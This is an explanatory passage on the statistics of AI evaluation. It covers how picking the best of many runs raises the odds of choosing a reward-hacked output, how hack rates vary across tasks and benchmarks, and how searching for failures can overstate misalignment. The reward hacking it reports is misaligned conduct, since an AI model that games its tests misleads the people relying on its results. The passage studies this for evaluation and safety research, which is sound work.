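Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra hacks a task in 0.8% of runs and that a hack always gets full marks. A team runs it 64 times and picks at random among the runs with full marks. If half of the honest runs also get full marks, the chance that the chosen run is a hack is 1.6%. If 1% of the honest runs do, the chance is 31%, and if none do, it is 40%, the maximum. Searching therefore increases the chance of choosing a hack most on tasks that the model can't yet do, which are also the tasks where a team is most likely to try many runs.

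The average rate may also hide large differences between tasks. If the model hacked 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24, its average would still be 0.8%. The best of 64 outputs would then almost certainly be a hack in that scenario, but the hack rate for best-of-64 outputs averaged over all 25 scenarios would be at most 4%.

Rates from one set of tasks may not carry over to another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 earlier models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, far below the worst rates in Gray Swan's test. A team planning a large search would do better to measure p on its own tasks and to read the winning run before using it.

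### Searching for failures

Safety researchers often try many situations and keep the one in which a model behaves worst. This can make a sound model look bad, for the same reasons that searching for a good output can be misleading.

If an AI judge wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000, it will flag about ten of 10,000 transcripts from a model that never misbehaves, and the most alarming of these could look convincing in a report. Human review can remove such mistakes, but a real failure can also mislead readers if it happens only in situations that would almost never arise. Jones and colleagues note that methods that optimise for failures can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice. These methods can also miss common failures by searching in the wrong place.

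Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* makes a similar point about evidence meant to persuade others. Enough optimisation pressure might make any model look misaligned, so researchers need to show that they did not apply too much.

Anthropic estimates how often certain failures occur on its Alignment Science Blog, but it advises caution about these estimates because it deliberately searched for interesting failures, and the scenarios often contained details tailored to the models under study. Another model might have a lower rate only because nobody had looked for the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

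One failure found this way still proves that the behaviour is possible. If it occurs once in a million ordinary requests, a model that handles a billion requests will produce it about 1,000 times. To estimate that rate, researchers need a fresh sample of situations that they did not choose because the model behaved badly in them. To compare two models fairly, they must search equally hard for failures in both.
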